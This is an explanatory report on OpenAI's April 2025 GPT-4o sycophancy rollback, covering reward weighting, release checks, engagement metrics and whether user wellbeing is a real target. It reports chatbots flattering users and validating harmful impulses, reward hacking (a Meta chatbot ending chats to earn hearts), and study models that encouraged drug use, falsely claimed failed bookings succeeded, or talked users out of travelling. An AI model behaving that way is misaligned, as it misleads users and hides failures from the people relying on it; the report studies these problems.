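# User wellbeing or engagement: what OpenAI says ChatGPT is for since the 2025 sycophancy rollback

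## How ChatGPT is trained, and what counts as a target

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to what a user types, and OpenAI updates or replaces that model several times a year. By February 2026, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). They use it for homework and coding, and many also ask it for personal advice.

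In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, telling users what pleased them at the expense of what was true or good for them. Over the following months, the company explained what had gone wrong and said that it wants ChatGPT to help people and does not measure success by how long they spend using it. How much such a statement changes the product depends on which stage of development it influences.

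### From base model to chatbot

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes three stages in making an update. Engineers start with a base model pre-trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. This model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. The engineers then fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models.

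The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored high. OpenAI bases the scores on many reward signals at once. According to OpenAI, these signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

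Signals can disagree about the same answer, so their weights matter as much as the signals themselves. OpenAI gave neither weights nor a formula in the post. The simplest way to combine them would be a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that engineers give it. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and two signals score the answers, one for accuracy and one for user approval, meaning how much the user likes the answer when reading it. In this invented example, a candid answer gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on approval, the candid answer wins by 0.75 to 0.62. With 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on approval, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.60. The flattering answer wins whenever the weight on accuracy is below about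 0.56. OpenAI believes the April failure came from a shift of roughly this kind, in which several changes together weakened its main reward signal.

Rewards can also teach models habits that nobody intended. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin". The habit still spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen that personality, and staff later found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Because model-written answers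 are reused in fine-tuning, a quirk can persist after the reward that encouraged it is gone. The episode was harmless, but it suggests that a model's behaviour is not a reliable guide to its company's intentions, or vice versa.

Engineers can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety testing of the model that followed GPT-4o, says system prompts are easy to change but have a weaker effect than further training.

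### The checks before release

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI described four kinds of checks that a trained model went through at the time as a candidate for release.

In offline evaluations, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of prompts and scores its answers on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Experienced model designers also do spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks". They talk to the candidate model at length and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. These checks are meant to catch what automated tests miss, and they depend on the designers' taste.

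Unlike the other evaluations, safety evaluations could block a launch if the results were bad. They mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. For the most advanced models, they also covered severe risks like cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to hold a model back.

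Finally, OpenAI ran small A/B tests, giving a random group of users the new version and comparing its results with the old version's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two side-by-side answers, and "usage patterns", which it did not define.

OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5 first with an offline evaluation and then in early A/B tests. The offline evaluation scored models on a fixed set of conversations, which allows a clean comparison on prompts likely to provoke sycophancy. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In the A/B tests, OpenAI sampled answers from real traffic, which gives a better idea of how often people encounter the problem. Sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

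### Three places where a goal can sit

A company can pursue a goal through the reward used in training, its choice between candidate models, or the business metrics it uses to judge the product. If it denies pursuing the goal in one of these ways, it could still be pursuing it in the others.

With GPT-5, OpenAI began using its sycophancy score as a reward signal, so training directly discouraged flattery. GPT-5 also came with a router, which decides which of several models handles a message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on measured correctness, which responses users prefer, and when users switch models manually.

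The choice between candidate models is easier to overlook. A company could train ten versions of a model, none of them on return visits, and release the one that brings the most people back the next day. If it did the same with every update, return visits would shape the product about as surely as if they had been in the reward. OpenAI has frequent opportunities to make such choices, since it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, and each combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

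Business metrics affect the model least directly. Companies use them to make decisions about features, prices and staffing, and a product team can raise them without retraining a model. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said that it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came to do, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It did not say whether it also uses return rates in deciding which model to release.

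### Target, limit and aspiration

Here, a target is a quantity that a company tries to raise or a standard it tries to meet through its training and release decisions. A limit is a constraint it must respect while pursuing something else. An aspiration is a stated hope that doesn't affect the company's decisions when it conflicts with another goal.

OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 treats helpfulness as the target and safety as a limit. The method aims to "maximize helpfulness subject to the safety policy's constraints." More helpfulness is always better, as long as the answer complies with the policy. An answer gets no added credit for being safer than the policy requires. If the training instead used a weighted sum of the two, a large enough gain in helpfulness could outweigh a small loss of safety.

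The same distinction applies to wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for them over a longer span than one conversation. One company might train its chatbot to raise wellbeing, while another might train for return visits and refuse to ship any model that does measurable harm. Both could truthfully say they take wellbeing seriously. But if two candidate models pass the harm check, the second company ships the one that brings more people back, even if the other would have done users more good.

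OpenAI itself uses the word "target" more loosely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a target for where the company wants its models' behaviour to go, usually written up to three months ahead of what they already do. That describes a plan, and a plan may or may not decide anything on the day of a release. Six tests help to tell:

1. The goal is defined well enough to measure, so that two people with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. In August 2025 OpenAI said it holds itself to one test: whether its staff would feel reassured "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support". Two employees could answer that differently, both in good faith.
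2. Someone measures it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, yet OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it.
3. The measurement enters training or the choice of model. Sycophancy met this condition when its score became a reward signal for GPT-5. A figure on a dashboard that nobody consults when picking a model does not.
4. A bad result can stop a release. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as launch-blocking, even when A/B tests look good.
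5. The goal wins when it conflicts with growth, that is, with more users, more use or more revenue. Only a real conflict can settle this. OpenAI has argued that the two go together, since people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe. Where that is true the test has nothing to work on, so the telling cases are changes that help users and cost the company use, or the reverse.
6. Outsiders can check. This asks less about the goal itself than about anyone's grounds for believing in it, since a company could pursue a target faithfully in private.

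A goal that the company measures and trains the model toward is a target, at least in the reward, though it may be a weak one if it has little weight. A goal that isn't used in training but can stop a release works as a limit. A goal is only an aspiration, even if the company sincerely holds it, when it neither shapes training nor can stop a release.

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's claims more easily than others. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, a figure that only the company can calculate from its own records. On the same day the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT's safety alerts to parents, using more than a dozen accounts it had created. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the test found alerts often came late or never. OpenAI objected that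 much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, and Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough.

Training is harder to inspect. The data and training chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in general terms and names no reward signals. It discloses less about the mix of rewards than the May 2025 post did about GPT-4o's.

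### The tests applied to a hospital

Suppose a hospital promises "patient health" on its posters, but its managers count the occupied beds each morning and use that count to decide which wards to expand.

"Patient health" is too vague to measure, but the hospital could define it, for example, as the share of hip-surgery patients who walk unaided a year later. If a clerk collects that figure and files it away, the hospital measures health but is still managed to fill beds. The managers might also close any operating theatre where infections pass 3%. Health then limits what they can do, but they go on filling beds as before while infections stay below 3%.

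Suppose a doctor proposes a rehabilitation programme that sends hip patients home after three days instead of six, and they recover better. Unless more patients arrive, half the beds they used will be empty. If the managers keep the programme and accept the lower count of occupied beds, health is their target. If they cancel it, health was an aspiration, though the posters promoting it may have been sincere. An inspector will be able to tell which it was by following patients after they leave, but not from the hospital's brochure alone.

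Hospital occupancy carries some information about the quality of care, because patients avoid hospitals with a bad name. But beds also fill up when patients stay too long, and the morning count is the same in both cases.

### Chronology

OpenAI's main statements and the events around them came in this order:

- **March 2025:** OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab publish research on emotional use of ChatGPT, which they introduce in OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*.
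- **24–28 April 2025:** OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update over two days and starts to withdraw it on 28 April; a first explanation follows in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.
- **2 May 2025:** OpenAI publishes its longer account of the failure and promises changes to its release process.
- **4 August 2025:** OpenAI states what it is optimizing ChatGPT for and introduces reminders to take a break.
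- **27 October 2025:** OpenAI names emotional reliance on AI as an area of its safety work in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.
- **25 March 2026:** OpenAI explains how it writes and uses the Model Spec.
- **7 October 2026:** OpenAI releases its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, including time spent.

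## User approval: how the April 2025 update came to flatter

OpenAI learns which answers users approve of from their thumbs-up clicks and their choices between two answers. This feedback is easy to gather and often informative, since someone whose broken spreadsheet ChatGPT has fixed has a good reason to click thumbs-up.

Whether an answer benefits a user depends on what happens after they read it. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to leave a steady job and open a café. It replies that the plan is inspired, and they click the thumbs-up that evening. If the café fails a year later, the rating stays the same. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why users may reward bad answers: they like answers that support their existing views, they rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and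 they can't see everything a chatbot did, such as whether it really booked a flight.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday 25 April. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for that Friday lists better timing in saving memories and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. According to the full note, as BGR quoted it, OpenAI also made "subtle changes" to the way the model responds, to make it more proactive.

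Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality. The same day, a user complained on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The word "lately" suggests the user had noticed the flattery before the update.

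Over the weekend, users posted examples. One had told ChatGPT about saving a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, and it appeared to reassure them (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Another asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times, 2025).

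OpenAI's staff monitored early usage and user feedback over those two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, but this could only be a stopgap. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) relays former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin's point that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights (the numbers that determine its output) and a prompt cannot simply switch it off.

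On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the previous version by Tuesday, and Altman said paying users would get it later that day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### OpenAI's two explanations

In a short explanation published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had adjusted GPT-4o's default personality and "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model overly supportive but insincere. It promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". It also said it would use training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, build more guardrails for honesty, let more users test models before release, expand its evaluations and give users more control over ChatGPT's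 personality.

Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. Measuring it would help with the café owner who regrets the advice within a month, but not with someone who stays satisfied because they never learn the advice was bad.

On 2 May OpenAI gave a much fuller account. It said that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had described sycophancy in April as uncomfortable and sometimes distressing, but now called it a possible safety problem, with mental health among its concerns. It said one of the biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI also gave the dates of the rollback and a more specific cause, described how it trains and reviews its models, and admitted that some testers had sensed a problem before release.

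In its April post, OpenAI described learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of how it shapes its models. In its May post, however, it said that this update had introduced an additional reward signal based on those clicks. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way, but it didn't explain how.

### How the reward tipped

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment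 and did not say what the primary signal measures.

The arithmetic is the same as for the weak business plan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share w of the total weight, the rewards are:

Frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

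The two answers tie when thumbs feedback carries one third of the weight. Above that, the flattering answer wins, for instance by 0.72 to 0.68 at w = 0.4. The primary signal is still higher for the frank answer, but it counts for less.

In the same example, two changes that are harmless separately can together make the flattering answer win. If thumbs carry a quarter of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.725 to 0.675. Now suppose fresher training data also makes flattering answers better written, raising their primary score from 0.6 to 0.7. Without the thumbs signal, the frank answer still wins by 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.725. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether anything like this happened.

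OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as models that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

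In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then used thumbs-ups, among other measures, to judge it. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in the trial for the same reason it had done well in training. To catch the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on what users liked, such as whether the model praised bad work.

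Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the evaluations and the A/B test were positive. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

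### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The Times describe much of what happened inside OpenAI, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o for the April update and narrowed them down to a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

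The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. The team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

OpenAI had mentioned only "usage patterns" among its A/B measures, whereas the employees described a specific one, the rate at which users returned daily, on which HH did well. HH therefore had an advantage in engagement as well as approval when OpenAI chose it. The reporters did not establish how much the return rate influenced that choice, and they did not report that it was part of the training reward. They did report that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company by then.

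The Slack channel is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Perhaps the team raised it informally and never recorded it as a formal finding. Even so, if the three employees are right, OpenAI released the update after staff had identified the problem by name.

The rollback also left ChatGPT with a version that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to GG, which it had released in late March, and Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates covered GG as well as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's posts described the restored version as more balanced, which may well be true in comparison with HH.

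### What researchers already knew

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already described this risk in 2023, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized for correct answers. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

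"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback was partly responsible for sycophancy by analysing 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had chosen the one they found more helpful. The paper used GPT-4 to label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

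Sharma and colleagues also tested Anthropic's preference model for Claude 2. A preference model is trained on such choices to score new answers, and its scores serve as a reward in training. On a set of 266 common misconceptions, the model scored a well-written answer endorsing the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. It did much better when the correction included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Training with this model's scores increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human approval was only part of the cause.

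Williams and colleagues studied feedback closer to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They trained small language models on such ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model still learned to recognize them and treated the others normally.

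Attempts to fix this worked only partly. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling. The harmful models often scored about the same as the originals on standard sycophancy tests, so a company that relies on one such test could miss the problem. The experiment shows that training with bad incentives can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which manipulation would be rewarded.

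By April 2025, OpenAI had good reason to test for sycophancy before adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, while OpenAI was still working on its own.

### Approval as a reward in real products

Meta has since reported training a chatbot on real users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart, and added its predictions to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of the chatbot, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts, and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety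 at 0.7 and 0.3. They then tested each version on users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means that about 128 messages in every 100,000 received a heart, up from 100. To get this gain, Meta gave up 16% of the helpfulness score, which is based on trained annotators' judgements. Safety scores fell too. The chatbot became more cheerful and started ending conversations needlessly, because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a quirk in the signal. It also shows that approval and engagement can diverge, since a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye may please users without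 keeping them engaged.

The hearts experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's A/B test. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted rate of hearts correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in live tests. Han and colleagues recommend using such predictions in release decisions, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. A company that used the prediction alone would mostly select for a positive tone.

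Another Meta team was more cautious about training on user approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Although Meta trained these characters to increase engagement, the team found that models predicting thumbs-ups were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the team compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and click it only after the final answer, so the signal discouraged useful questions. The team kept the predictions only to help select examples for fine-tuning.

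### Why a weak preference can be enough

Newer evidence suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly than this history might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between two answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Most often the two answers were equally agreeable, and people often favoured agreement where the user was right.

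But the exceptions matter for ChatGPT. Where the user had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the difference was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values, but rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it is a website where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions.

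Training can also turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this model, training gives each answer y a new probability proportional to

π(y) · exp(βr(y))

Here π(y) is the answer's probability before training, r(y) is its reward, and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Take the earlier example with 40% of the weight on thumbs, where the flattering answer gets 0.72 and the frank one 0.68. Suppose the model flattered 30% of the time before training. With the same reward difference of only 0.04, it flatters 39% of the time after training with β = 10 and 76% of the time with β = 50.

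Shapira and colleagues prove that light training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with mistaken users earn more reward, on average, than answers that correct them. Heavy training can increase it even when corrections earn more on average, because a few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores dominate, so comparing averages can't rule out an increase under heavy training. A model that almost never agrees with false claims to begin with will change little.

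They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. In the example, a penalty of 0.04 would be enough. In practice, a company would also need a reliable way to tell when the user is mistaken, or it would penalize the model for agreeing with people who are right.

Personalization may add to the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before the user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. This makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible, though the study did not test ChatGPT's memory feature.

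### What OpenAI promised on 2 May

In the May post, OpenAI listed six changes to its process:

1. It will explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing both quantitative and qualitative evidence. Its safety review will formally treat behaviour issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns. OpenAI commits to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
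2. In some cases, it plans to add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users can give direct feedback before launch.
3. It will give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision to release a model.
4. It will improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments, and is working to do so quickly.
5. It will better evaluate whether models follow its principles of behaviour, as set out in the Model Spec, including in areas its tests do not yet cover well.
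6. It will announce updates to ChatGPT's models proactively, whether "subtle" or not, and explain the known limitations of each.

OpenAI also said in the post that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would make personal advice a more meaningful part of its safety work.

The first promise is the strongest. It makes behaviour a limit on what OpenAI may release. If OpenAI had followed it in April, the testers' unease could have been enough to stop HH. But the promise gives no threshold, so staff must still decide how much unease is too much, and outsiders can't watch them decide. Outsiders can check the sixth promise much more easily, by comparing the release notes with what they see in ChatGPT.

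The six promises OpenAI made in May are mostly about detecting flattery in a model after training, and none concerns the reward used in training. OpenAI did not say it would drop the thumbs signal or cap its weight, although in April it had promised to revise how it uses feedback. It added a sycophancy score to the reward only later, with GPT-5.

### The case for warmth

Some users like the behaviour that OpenAI set out to remove. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. It estimates that 9.96% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.46% negative. Many people found the flattery merely irritating and told ChatGPT to be more critical. Others, including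 people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, valued the affirmation, and some said it had saved their lives.

One commenter, who identified as a mental health practitioner, said that GPT-4o called people wonderful but also told them that it had taken courage to seek support. Another compared its manner to "unconditional positive regard", the acceptance that the psychologist Carl Rogers thought essential to therapy. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, and that chatbots should adapt to context.

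Their figures are rough because they searched for 73 keywords, many only loosely related to sycophancy, and estimated sentiment from a list of emotional words. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and their comments show what they valued, not whether it helped them. Still, the study suggests that not everyone who complained about a colder ChatGPT wanted to be lied to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users told OpenAI they felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

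Much of what these users describe is also compatible with honesty. A chatbot can tell someone that leaving a bad marriage took courage and that their plan for the money is unwise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. But warmth and flattery may be hard to separate in practice. The paper cites a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

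OpenAI has responded by letting users choose among personalities, an idea it had already raised in the April post. This works well for tone, since people reasonably differ about how much encouragement they want. It is less clear what OpenAI should do when someone who has chosen a friendly personality proposes something foolish. They may want a kind correction, or to hear that they are right, as many Chatbot Arena voters seem to when they are in the wrong.

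## Engagement: time spent, return visits and revenue

A user who hears what they hoped to hear may click thumbs-up and may also come back the next day. The return visit counts as engagement, meaning how much people use a product. Companies measure engagement in several ways and make money from it through subscriptions and advertising.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise without helping users more |
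|---|---|---|
| Session length | Minutes in one sitting | Answers end with an offer that tempts the user to go on |
| Messages | Prompts that users send | A vague answer forces two follow-up questions |
| Clicks | Taps on links, buttons or suggestions | A suggestion makes people curious and leads nowhere |
| Daily active users | Different people who use the product on a given day | People who used to come on Sundays look in every evening |
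| Weekly active users | Different people who use it in a given week | A promotion brings in people who gain little |
| Retention | Share of users who come back within a day, week or month | People feel uneasy without the product |
| Subscriptions | People who pay a regular fee | People forget to cancel |
| Advertising revenue | Money that advertisers pay | The product gives more answers, which leaves more room for ads |

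One change can move these measures in opposite directions. If ChatGPT starts to answer recipe questions fully in one reply instead of three, message counts and session length fall, but daily active users may rise because getting an answer takes less effort.

Frequent use also affects daily and weekly counts of active users differently. Someone who plans meals with ChatGPT every Sunday and someone who chats with it every evening each add one person to the weekly count. The evening user also adds one person to the average daily count, but the Sunday user adds only a seventh, so a company that wants a higher daily count gains seven times as much from the evening user.

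### What OpenAI gave up in August 2025

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI set aside two of these measures, time spent and clicks. It wrote that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", and gave the example of ChatGPT Agent, which can book a doctor's appointment while the user does something else. On the same day, it began showing users a pop-up during long sessions to suggest a break, with the buttons "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

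OpenAI kept daily, weekly and monthly return as measures because, it said, they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

OpenAI still records time spent, as its October 2026 figures on teenagers show, and it did not say it had stopped. It said in the post that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not explain how it measures whether people did what they came for. Return visits are much easier to measure. When two versions of ChatGPT differ slightly, staff will have a precise figure for return visits and perhaps only a rough one for usefulness.

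### Two versions with equal sessions

Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT, each on a million people who use it every week. The numbers are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per session | 10 | 10 |
| Days of use per week, one session a day | 3 | 6 |
| Minutes per week | 30 | 60 |
| Weekly active users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average daily active users | 429,000 | 857,000 |

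The two versions would tie on session length, but a company that judged them by daily return would choose Version B. Its users would then spend twice as long on ChatGPT each week, even though nobody was trying to increase time spent. A company that stops measuring session length therefore loses that reason to prolong conversations but can still have a reason to bring people back more often.

The company could even shorten the sessions. If Version B took eight minutes a day, its users would still spend 48 minutes a week on it, 60% more than users of Version A. A break reminder that appears only in long sessions would make no difference to either group.

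Version B may well be the better product. People may use it on three more days because it can help with spreadsheets at work and Version A can't. But they may also be going back to it every evening for reassurance about the same quarrel. The table would look the same in both cases, so to know which was happening, the company would have to find out what people did on the extra days and whether they were glad of it later.

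### The argument that return shows usefulness

"Our goals are aligned with yours," OpenAI wrote in August 2025, because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will subscribe. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. When ChatGPT helps people, they come back.
2. When people come back, it is because ChatGPT has helped them.
3. So a version that brings more people back helps people more.
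4. People who keep coming back are more likely to pay, so OpenAI's revenue rises with the benefit to users.

Help often brings people back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, discussed the product's growth in an August 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. He attributed about a third of it to better models, a third to features such as search, and a third to making ChatGPT easier to start using, for instance without logging in. On that account, ChatGPT use grew largely because the product had improved. But some help ends the need for more, as when a student finally understands fractions and has less reason to ask about them.

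The converse, that people return because ChatGPT has helped them, is weaker. People also open apps out of habit. Someone who has ChatGPT write every awkward email may get a good email each time but become less able to write the next one alone. Flattery can bring people back too. The flattering April 2025 version, called HH, had a better daily return rate in testing, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it judged it bad for users.

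Visits can rise without people getting more help, even if most visits are useful. Suppose people make 100 visits to the old version and 90 are useful. A new version gets 105 visits, and the extra five are pure habit. About 86% of visits are still useful, so a user survey would still show good results, but the change has helped nobody. A company choosing between versions needs to know whether the extra visits are useful, and it can't learn much about that from an average over all visits.

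How return visits affect revenue depends on how OpenAI charges. With a fixed monthly fee, an extra hour of chatting brings in no revenue and adds to OpenAI's computing costs. Turley told Heath that OpenAI has no "particular incentive" to maximize users' time, and contrasted this with social media, where he thought the business pushes against doing the right thing. He was right about the time subscribers spend. But OpenAI still loses money when they cancel, and a lonely subscriber who makes friends may cancel, so the company has a reason to make ChatGPT hard to give up as well as useful.

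OpenAI says it wants only some kinds of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it calls its aim "healthy engagement", and a spokesperson told them that ChatGPT is meant to help users "thrive and reach their goals". Turley told Heath that he hadn't wanted to build something people would call their only friend, as some did with GPT-4o, and that he regarded this as a side effect worth studying.

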